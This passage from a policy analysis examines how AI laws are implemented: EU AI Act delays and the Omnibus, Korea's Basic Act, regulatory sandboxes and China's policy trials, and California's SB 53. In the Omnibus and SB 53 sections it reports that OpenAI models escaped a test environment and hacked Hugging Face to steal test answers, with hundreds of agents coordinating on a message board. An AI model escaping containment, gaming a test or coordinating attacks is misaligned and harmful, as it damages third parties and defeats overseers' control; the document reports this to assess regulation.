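The AI Act's implementation now provides evidence beyond that from aid. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules applying in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, both on schedule. The largest part, the rules for high-risk systems, was due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. Six days before the first of those dates, the AI Omnibus came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules on hiring tools are now due to apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

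### Late standards

The Act leaves the detail of its high-risk rules to technical standards. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to write them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

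A company that complies without a standard has to choose its own tests and pass marks, and it does not get the legal presumption in its favour. A large software firm can pay lawyers and engineers to defend its choices to an inspector, while a start-up may prefer to wait for a standard.

Adam Leon Smith's *What happened*, a newsletter post on the standards, attributes the delay to a tight timetable, the complexity of the work and the standards bodies' limited resources. The committee responsible is one of the largest and most diverse in the recent history of European standards, and it must reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards. A committee writing a standard for bias in hiring tools has nothing comparable to the decades of agreed measurements available for lifts.

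In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already working on the standards to complete six of the most delayed drafts. This was probably sensible, but it reduced the broad participation that had slowed the process. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission has been drafting guidelines in case of further delay. Even if the standards arrive then, the makers of hiring tools will have about eight months to redesign their products to meet them.

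### Late guidance and missing authorities

Companies also lacked official guidance on whether the rules covered them. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties were due to apply. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing.

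Before using a high-risk AI system, some organisations must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. This template was even later than the other documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in late November 2026, more than three months after the duty was originally due to apply.

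Member states were late too. Each had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside certifiers, by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both authorities. Twelve had named one or published plans, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

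The delay has little to do with wealth. Germany's current government introduced its first proposal in September 2025, a month after the deadline, and its bill was still before parliament the following June. Berlin Perspectives' *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) describes the government's attempt to make supervision coherent while respecting the federal constitution and promoting innovation. Cyprus gave the whole job to one commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among fifteen existing bodies. The Commission can begin infringement proceedings against a country that names no authority, but these are slow.

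A deadline is hard for 27 governments to all meet, even when each is fairly reliable. If each had a 95 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be on time is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 percent. If one country is late, the others can still enforce the Act. But the EU wanted uniform protection across a single market, and a company that breaks the rules can operate from a country that isn't enforcing them yet.

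Some of these delays also caused others. Many medical devices that contain high-risk AI need a certificate from an outside certifier. A certifier cannot obtain approval under the Act until its country has a notifying authority, and it cannot easily assess a device without a standard. A country that was a year late in naming its authority could therefore hold up manufacturers who had met all their legal obligations.

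### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) cited all three kinds of delay as reasons to amend the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the proposal originally tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards being ready. That would have made the duties prepared rules, but the Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and nobody can postpone the duties by drafting standards slowly, but the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

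| Rules | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a machine; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
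| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The last row shows the Omnibus's main addition. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell an AI system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a general image generator that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such material, unless the company has reasonable safeguards against this. The ban required a new law because the Commission could not have added it by delegated act.

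The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the Office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The Office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that keeps breaking the rules.

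Other changes loosened the Act. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently; they need only take measures to help them learn. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some AI functions in products out of the high-risk class. In the largest structural change, most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery such as industrial robots, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028. If it does, workers should be equally well protected, but Europe will have moved slightly away from one law for every sector and towards the sectoral rules that the Commission rejected in 2021.

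The legislators also rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the Parliament and the governments kept the duty and only simplified the form. Outsiders can therefore still see which companies have claimed the exemption.

The postponement also allows more products to avoid the duties. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Software changes often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates authorities treat as significant.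 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, as the 2024 Act already required.

### Two readings of the delay

One reading is that Europe wrote a plan that nobody could carry out in the time allowed. The high-risk rules depended on standards, guidelines, national authorities and certifiers, and none of these was fully ready four months before the deadline. The European Parliament and the governments had set the dates but had little control over most of the people who had to meet them. Easterly's criticism of aid planners, that many bodies share the responsibility and none answers for the result, applies here almost unchanged.

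The shortage of staff supports this reading. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that describes the Act as a former blueprint for other governments that has become a cautionary tale. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also describes a gap that more staff would not close. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

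The opposite reading is that legislators corrected the framework and kept its core. The Act still has its bans, risk categories and most of the requirements for high-risk systems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers began on 2 August 2026. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. In those eight months, legislators also banned a harm that the 2024 text had not singled out.

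The parts of the law that took effect on time depended on less preparatory work. The ban on scraping the internet for faces needs no technical standard. The duties for general-purpose models have a single supervisor, and companies could use a code of practice while they waited for standards. The code was published about two months late, in July 2025, but the duties still began on schedule three weeks later. Delay seems to depend less on how many subjects a law covers than on how many separate bodies must finish their work before it can operate. The two are related, because a law for every sector needs more standards and more inspectors.

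Narrower laws can be delayed for the same reason. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices covers one industry, yet in 2023 legislators gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few certifiers. Critics of the AI Act therefore cannot blame its whole delay on its breadth. The comparison is only a limited defense of the Act, though, because its supporters could already see from the medical-device rules where a product-safety law was likely to be delayed.

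The self-correction reading is also too generous in one respect, because moving a deadline responds to a problem without necessarily solving it. The Omnibus addresses some of the causes by letting certifiers use a single application for approval under several laws, and by letting those already approved for other product rules assess AI in the same products for eighteen months. But the AI Office has no guarantee of more money for staff, because the European Parliament and Council only call on the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

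The next year should provide better evidence. If the remaining standards appear by spring 2027 and the high-risk duties begin that December, the Omnibus will appear to have fixed the timetable. If legislators postpone the duties again for the same reasons, that will strongly suggest that the framework is too demanding for the institutions that have to run it. The duties could also begin on time without being enforced, so researchers would need to count trained inspectors, inspections, and corrected or withdrawn products in each country. They would also need to know whether hiring tools treated applicants any better afterwards.

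Legislators' reasons for making further changes also matter. If they were learning from experience, they would drop duties that had proved useless and strengthen those that had worked. Amendments that still followed regulated companies' complaints after inspectors had begun to report results would suggest that legislators were yielding to pressure.

### South Korea's Basic Act

South Korea has followed Europe in adopting a broad AI law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect as planned on 22 January 2026. It applies across the economy and also promotes the AI industry. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label the output. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, which include AI used in health care, energy supply, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing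 power have extra safety duties.

The Korean government met its deadline partly by making its law less demanding than the EU's. The Korean law has no list of banned practices like the EU's, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the EU's rules on high-risk AI is at least €15 million, hundreds of times as much. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and that grace period has not yet ended.

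When companies were unprepared, Europe postponed their duties but kept the penalties in its law, while South Korea put the duties into effect and delayed only the penalties. The Korean method helps a government learn, because companies have to try to comply and officials can see where they struggle before fining anyone. Its weakness is that a company may ignore a duty that carries no immediate penalty and only a small one later. South Korea has shown that a government can start a comprehensive law on time, but it has not yet shown that a government can enforce one, because the fines have not begun.

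Colorado's experience was closer to Europe's. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but legislators delayed its start date in 2025, before companies had to comply with any of it.

### Copied laws

A government with fewer officials than Germany or South Korea can still pass a law like theirs. It then risks isomorphic mimicry, which Andrews and colleagues observed in donor-funded reforms. This means copying the form of a working institution without its abilities. The copied law can do harm as well as fail, because it satisfies outsiders and so reduces the pressure to build a capable agency, and because honest companies pay for paperwork that their competitors ignore.

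Colombia, Bangladesh and Ghana may struggle to put a comprehensive framework into effect on time. All three have been drafting AI rules that draw on the European model, but none has the specialist staff to enforce them. Colombian ministers sent Congress a bill in July 2025 that would sort AI systems by risk and ban some of them. A law on the European pattern needs people who can audit training data, certifiers who can test a medical device, and a standards body with time for the work. Several rich European countries failed to name the responsible office within a year of the Act entering into force, so a country that starts with fewer engineers in government should expect to take longer.

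Draft laws are weak evidence of mimicry, however. Legislators may remove the duties that their country cannot enforce, or the government may hire the staff before the law takes effect. A country may also have a practical reason to copy the EU's rules. A Colombian company that sells hiring software in Spain will have to meet the EU's requirements anyway, and with a matching law at home it would not have to design a second version. The case for mimicry would be more convincing if a government adopted the full set of European duties, gave the regulator no budget for them, and then cited the law to donors or investors as proof that it had AI under control.

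The same test applies inside the EU. The AI Act binds member states directly, so they all acquired its form at once. The six countries without an authority in June 2026 were visibly unprepared. Mimicry would be harder to spot in a country that gave the title of market surveillance authority to an existing telecoms regulator and hired nobody, because the Future of Life Institute's count would record that country as ready. Every member state has named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, but this mostly meant listing existing institutions, such as Latvia's ombudsman.

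Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act closely enough for isomorphic mimicry (adopting the form of a law without the means to enforce it) to become widespread. South Korea adopted heavier duties for riskier uses but left out the bans and the large fines. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no penalties, and Britain has relied mainly on its existing regulators. Vietnam, which passed a law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, is closer to the European model. Most governments seem to have borrowed individual ideas from the EU, and the EU's own postponement gives them a reason to wait before borrowing more. The risk of mimicry is a good reason to ask any government with a new AI law who will enforce it, but the evidence does not yet show that such laws have spread without the means to enforce them.

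## Whether sandboxes and pilots teach regulators what they need to know

A regulatory sandbox can help a company without teaching the regulator anything, and what the regulator does learn may not make anyone safer. If a company tests interview-scoring software under supervision, for example, it may find investors more easily afterwards, the authority may discover which legal requirements confuse companies or achieve nothing, and job applicants may get fairer treatment, which is the point of the law. Researchers have measured the help to firms fairly well, what regulators learn much less, and the effect on harm hardly at all. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that supporters of AI sandboxes cite Britain's financial sandbox as evidence that the model works. However, the best-known British study measured how much money firms raised.

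### Money for British start-ups

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that after entering the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, financial-technology firms were 50 percent more likely to raise any capital at all and raised 15 percent more of it. The firms also survived longer and patented more.

Firms that enter a sandbox differ from those that stay out, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), deals with this in two ways. The FCA admitted firms in five cohorts between 2016 and 2019, so Cornelli and colleagues first compared firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later, 56 start-ups in all. They then compared 54 of these with 158 similar firms that never entered, matched on age, industry, location, stage of business and the chief executive's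 gender. Both methods gave an increase of about 15 percent.

The increases are real but modest. Firms in the sample raised money in only about 6 percent of quarters, and entry added 3 percentage points to that. Because most quarters had no funding, the 15 percent figure reflects both more frequent fundraising and larger sums, so it does not mean that a typical funding round grew by 15 percent.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same scheme and concluded that the FCA had mostly picked firms that were already doing well. They paired each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms raised capital in 17 percent of quarters and the others in 13 percent, but the sandbox firms' rate was 20 percent before they entered and 16 percent afterwards. They found no significant improvement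 in funding, assets or staff after entry.

The two studies conflict on whether participants benefit. Hellmann and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how each statistical model treats a firm's age and location. Their funding comparison also includes only 38 sandbox firms, so it could miss a moderate benefit.

Hellmann and colleagues did find signs that other firms gained. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more companies there raised money a year later. One explanation is that competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by taking short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same answer. However, the statistical evidence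 is thin, since the link was significant in only three of the eight later periods tested, and only weakly in one of those.

Neither study measures safety, because neither counts customers who lost money, bought an unsuitable product or complained. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. More new firms in an industry could lower prices, or could bring more products that regulators do not understand.

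### A stamp of approval

Some of the funding seems to come from the sandbox's reputation. Cornelli and colleagues found that investment rose in the first quarter after entry, although a test lasted six months, so investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit a firm rather than to its test results. The increase was largest for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who had the least other information about them. The FCA's advice probably helped too, since firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less.

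Cornelli and colleagues consider this signal useful because the FCA admits only firms that it thinks offer a real innovation with benefits for consumers. Critics say it gives firms credibility they have not earned. Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the effect "riskwashing", meaning that the scheme makes financial technology look safer while claiming to tame its risks. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, worry more that the privileges of firms inside the sandbox may unfairly harm competitors outside it.

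Investors were probably right about what mattered to them, since Hellmann and colleagues found that sandbox firms were stronger businesses than their peers. But a customer may take the same endorsement as a promise of safety. A company selling a hiring tool could tell supermarkets that its product had completed a government sandbox, and few personnel managers would know that this does not prove compliance with the AI Act. No study has measured how often customers make that mistake.

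### What financial regulators learned

*Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), by the law professor Hilary Allen, reviews ten years of financial sandboxes and finds little evidence that they improved regulation. Allen has criticised the model since 2019, so she is not a neutral judge, but her main objection is hard to answer. Firms choose whether to apply, so a regulator learns nothing from the sandbox about firms that already obey the law and need no help, or about firms that insist the law does not apply to them. The regulator may most need to understand the second group.

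Allen also fears that regulators who have chosen a firm will want it to succeed. They may adopt the firm's view of its product, especially if they lack technical staff of their own, and may be reluctant to tell other authorities about its failures.

In its own assessment, published in 2017, the FCA was satisfied with consumer protection partly because it had worked with firms to design safeguards for their tests. This shows how easily a regulator can mistake activity for results, and it resembles USAID's practice of counting the people who attended its training sessions. Designing safeguards gives a regulator reason to expect less harm, but someone still has to check whether less harm occurred.

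The most direct evidence on what regulators learn comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Allen reports that Sarro found regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had harmed customers enough to attract public attention. They also kept using sandbox tools to supervise platforms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. The sandbox was supposed to help regulators spot unfamiliar risks early, though cryptocurrency may be an unusually hard case.

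Sandboxes also require substantial resources. A 2019 report backed by the United Nations found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated what they would need. It concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Cross-border schemes have been harder still. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first joint round of tests, but only two firms reached live testing. This suggests that the joint sandboxes allowed by the AI Act may also struggle.

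### China's policy experiments

Governments also pilot their own policies, and China has done so more than almost any other country. A central ministry there usually tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examined these trials since 1980 and concluded that the central government had often drawn the wrong lessons from them. The figures below come from their 2021 working paper, which covers 633 experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions.

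China's planning commission tells ministries to choose representative places for policy experiments. Yet in 80.7 percent of experiments, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out, and in about half of all experiments the gap was too large to be explained by chance. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to career incentives. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were more likely to be promoted, and ambitious leaders joined more experiments. Ministries also assigned about 29 percent more experiments to a province once they had a minister who had worked there.

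Local governments then put extra effort into making the trials succeed. They spent about 5 percent more than usual on the policy area being tested, and leaders with more to gain from promotion spent even more. When a policy went national, the places that adopted it did not increase their spending in the same way.

A careful central government could have allowed for both problems. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at trials in counties that happened to receive a windfall from land sales, which can improve the local economy whether or not the policy on trial is any good. If a county's land revenue doubled during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, because ministries were partly crediting the policy with the effects of the windfall.

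Unrepresentative trial sites can hide a reform's losses. One reform of county finances let provinces bypass prefectures and deal directly with counties. The first trial counties were much richer than average, and richer counties gained from the reform while poorer ones lost. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. Later rounds included many poorer counties, and the government never adopted the reform nationally. A long trial may sometimes correct its early bias in this way.

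### How a trial overstates a benefit

A hiring example shows how the two errors add up. Suppose a government is considering a rule that makes employers check their hiring tools for bias. A quarter of employers have large personnel departments, and there the rule would save 20 qualified applicants in every thousand from wrongful rejection. At the other employers, where staff have less time for the checks, it would save 4. If all employers receive the same number of applications, the national average is

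0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8

Now suppose that employers volunteer for a trial, and three quarters of the volunteers have large personnel departments. The average among them is

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16

During the trial, inspectors also visit every employer each week, which they could never do nationally, and these visits save another 4 applicants per thousand. The trial therefore shows a benefit of 20, which is two and a half times the true figure. In general, if s is the share of well-staffed employers in the trial, r their share in the country, R and P the rule's benefit at well-staffed and other employers, and b the benefit of the extra effort, the trial overstates the national benefit by

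(s − r)(R − P) + b

Here that is 0.5 × 16 + 4, or 12. Comparing the volunteers with similar employers outside the trial would not remove the error, because the estimate of 20 would be correct for those employers under those conditions but wrong for the country.

In this example the benefit falls by 60 percent when the rule goes national. Wang and Yang estimate that the effect of Chinese policies on local economic growth fell by 74 percent outside the trial sites. Some of that fall probably has another cause, which is that governments adopt the policies with the best trial results, and some of those results are due to luck that won't be repeated elsewhere.

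None of this shows that China would have done better without trials, a question that Wang and Yang leave open. Later work suggests that it would have done worse, and a biased trial can still be better than an untested national policy. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) finds that China shifted towards central control after 2013, which reduced local adaptation of policies. The 2025 paper behind that article estimates that the economy has lost significantly more than it has gained from this shift.

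The bias is also avoidable. Wang and Yang cite other researchers who found little of it among the American states that lead in adopting new policies, or in trials of microcredit and cash payments run by research organisations. The people running those trials had less reason to choose places likely to produce good results.

### What AI sandboxes have produced

Spain opened the first AI sandbox in the European Union, partly to find out how workable the AI Act's requirements were. In April 2025, the Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) selected 12 high-risk systems and promised technical guides based on the experience. The AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published the guides that December. One of them, *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, uses invented high-risk systems to help answer participants' most common questions. Eleven systems had completed the sandbox when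 it closed in June 2026, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Spain's regulators therefore learned where companies find the Act confusing, and the guides make this useful knowledge available to companies that never took part. But the guides explain the Act's duties without altering them, so the sandbox has improved the advice and not the rules. The Act changed a month after the sandbox closed, but the European Parliament and Council attributed the change mainly to delays in putting the Act into effect.

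France's trial of a chatbot for jobseekers also ended in advice rather than a new rule. Of the three schemes, only Utah's was followed by a binding rule, the law on mental-health chatbots. Utah's was also the only scheme working on a subject its legislators had not yet settled. The law's passage does not show whether it has made users of these chatbots safer.

The rest of the European Union has little to report yet. By August 2025, five other member states were setting up a sandbox and sixteen had not announced any plans, according to a count cited by the European Parliament Think Tank. The Regulatory Review reports that Spain's was still the only one operating when legislators agreed in May 2026 to move the sandbox deadline to August 2027.

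The new timetable leaves regulators almost no time to learn from sandboxes before the main duties begin. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and a company applies at once. The authority may take three months to decide, and a short test lasts another three. The company would finish in February 2028, two months after the rules on hiring tools start to apply. The first exit reports from such countries could help legislators revise those rules, but would arrive too late to help anyone prepare for them.

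European sandboxes also risk repeating both Chinese errors. The Commission's draft selection criteria include commercial viability, which favours strong companies much as China's trials favoured rich counties. Experts accompanied Spain's participants throughout, but thousands of other companies will have to comply without that help. A requirement that eleven well-supported teams could meet may still be too hard for an ordinary start-up.

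Even good results from one sandbox may not reach the people who can change the rules. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* points out that a single test is too small to persuade the European Commission. National authorities would have to combine results from many tests, without the common framework that Buscemi and colleagues found missing. If Spain and Poland measure bias differently, nobody can combine their findings. The paper proposes a shared technical environment in which authorities and companies measure properties such as accuracy and bias consistently. It also reports that companies fear a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. That fear could keep away the companies with the hardest legal problems, from which regulators could learn most.

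### Trials that could answer a safety question

The studies of sandboxes and pilots measured very different things:

| Study | Help to firms | Knowledge for regulators | Fewer harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelli and colleagues, Britain | Funding, survival, patents | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hellmann and colleagues, Britain | Size, funding, new competitors | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sarro, Canada | Not measured | How regulators noticed risks | Harms that prompted action, but no overall count |
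| Wang and Yang, China | Not measured | Whether trial results held nationally | Not measured |

To fill the last column, a regulator would have to plan for it before the trial starts. For example, to test the safeguard that a recruiter must listen to every interview the software scores poorly, the regulator could recruit 40 employers and draw lots, so that 20 adopt it in January and the other 20 in July. For six months the second group would show what happens without the safeguard. The FCA admitted firms in rounds, which made the study by Cornelli and colleagues possible, but it did not choose the order by lot. Nobody in the later group would lose any protection they have now, although a regulator could not fairly make people wait for a safeguard it already knew to be effective.

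The choice of participants matters as much as the comparison. Chinese trials were more representative when the central government assigned the sites than when places could volunteer. An agency with the legal power could pick employers at random from all those that use such software, as in the policy sandboxes that Cohen and colleagues propose. An agency that has to rely on volunteers can still report the results separately for large and small employers. In the earlier example, anyone could then reweight the results to match the country as a whole, which would cut the estimate from 20 to 12. The remaining error of 4 would disappear only if inspectors visited no more often during the trial than they could afterwards.

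The regulator also has to decide in advance what counts as harm. It might measure the share of qualified applicants with a regional accent whom the employer rejects, and have independent recruiters judge who is qualified without seeing the software's score. It would then announce how far that share must fall to justify keeping the safeguard. Otherwise it could look through dozens of measures at the end and find one that had improved by luck. The evaluators of the Millennium Villages in northern Ghana took care to avoid this.

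Regulators also need to publish failures. Wang and Yang found that Chinese ministries rarely cancelled failed experiments openly. The experiments just stopped spreading, so other governments could repeat the mistakes without knowing it. Companies' control over exit reports creates a similar problem in Europe. Regulators could address this by publishing a list of every system at the start, with the question each test is meant to answer, and reporting an outcome for each one at the end. They could leave out company names and trade secrets. For Spain's sandbox, such a report would explain why one of the 12 selected systems did not finish.

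Even a well-designed sandbox is too small to detect some dangers. Suppose 24 percent of high-risk systems would cause a serious incident during a test. The chance that eleven systems would all get through without one is 0.76¹¹, or about 5 percent. If all eleven did, regulators could just about rule out a failure rate of one in four, but they would learn very little about whether the rate was one in a hundred. By contrast, a single hiring tool may score thousands of applicants during a test, which is enough to reveal a common bias in that tool. Sandboxes are much better at detecting frequent, measurable harms of this kind than at detecting rare disasters.

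Trials this careful require money and staff, so regulators should save them for questions that only real use can answer, such as whether a recruiter's review catches the software's mistakes. A company that only wants to know whether the Act covers its product needs a prompt reply from an advice office.

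## Whether provisional rules are revised when evidence changes

A trial achieves little if legislators leave the rule unchanged afterwards. Supporters of iterative rules therefore write ways to revise a rule into the rule, usually using one of four methods. A review clause requires an agency to examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force whatever the agency finds. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends the rule unless legislators vote to keep it. A code of practice keeps the details outside the statute, so regulators and companies can rewrite them without a new law. An adjustable threshold lets an agency change a number in the rule, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's computing-power threshold.

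### Older review and expiry clauses

American agencies have long had to re-examine some of their rules. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reported on nine agencies that had carried out more than 1,300 reviews since 2001. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to further action more often. This is probably partly because agencies tend to choose a review when they already suspect a problem. A required review may also lead to no change because the rule works. Still, the record gives little reason to think that a statutory deadline alone leads agencies to find many faults.

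Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, with mixed results. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them. About three dozen states followed within a few years, and around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law and had a commission with permanent staff prepare each decision. Since 1977 Texas legislators have abolished around forty agencies after these reviews and merged around fifty more.

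The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows how renewal can become routine. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times. The government secretly used one of those two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended that practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The expiry date helped by forcing a vote that year, but Congress had renewed the power at earlier expiry dates, when the public did not know about the bulk collection.

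A rule can also expire before anyone knows whether it works. In 1994 Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. The ban allowed people to keep the weapons and large magazines they already owned, so researchers could not yet measure its full effect when it expired.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their safety practices and others check them. It warned that early policy choices are hard to undo, and called for every threshold to come with a way to replace the measure itself, not just the number. For example, a threshold based on computing power might one day have to be based on a model's number of users instead.

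Newsom signed the resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

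The law requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether to redefine which models and companies the law covers, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

The first serious test came before any of those official reports was due. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency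 Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

The gap comes from the definition of an incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a risk large enough to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear whether the hack had to be reported. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.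 *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

The reviews required by SB 53 would probably not have revealed this fault in its definition of a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology has to advise on three other definitions. The annual summary covers only critical safety incidents, so it need not include an escape that falls below the threshold, and a review that relies on reports under a definition will rarely reveal that the definition is too narrow.

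### How fast California responded

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, started a revision by giving officials two months to consider a wider definition of incidents, outside verifiers based inside AI companies, independent checks of companies' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. OpenAI also asked the state to toughen the AI law that the company had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

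*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations released on 18 November. Under them, the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

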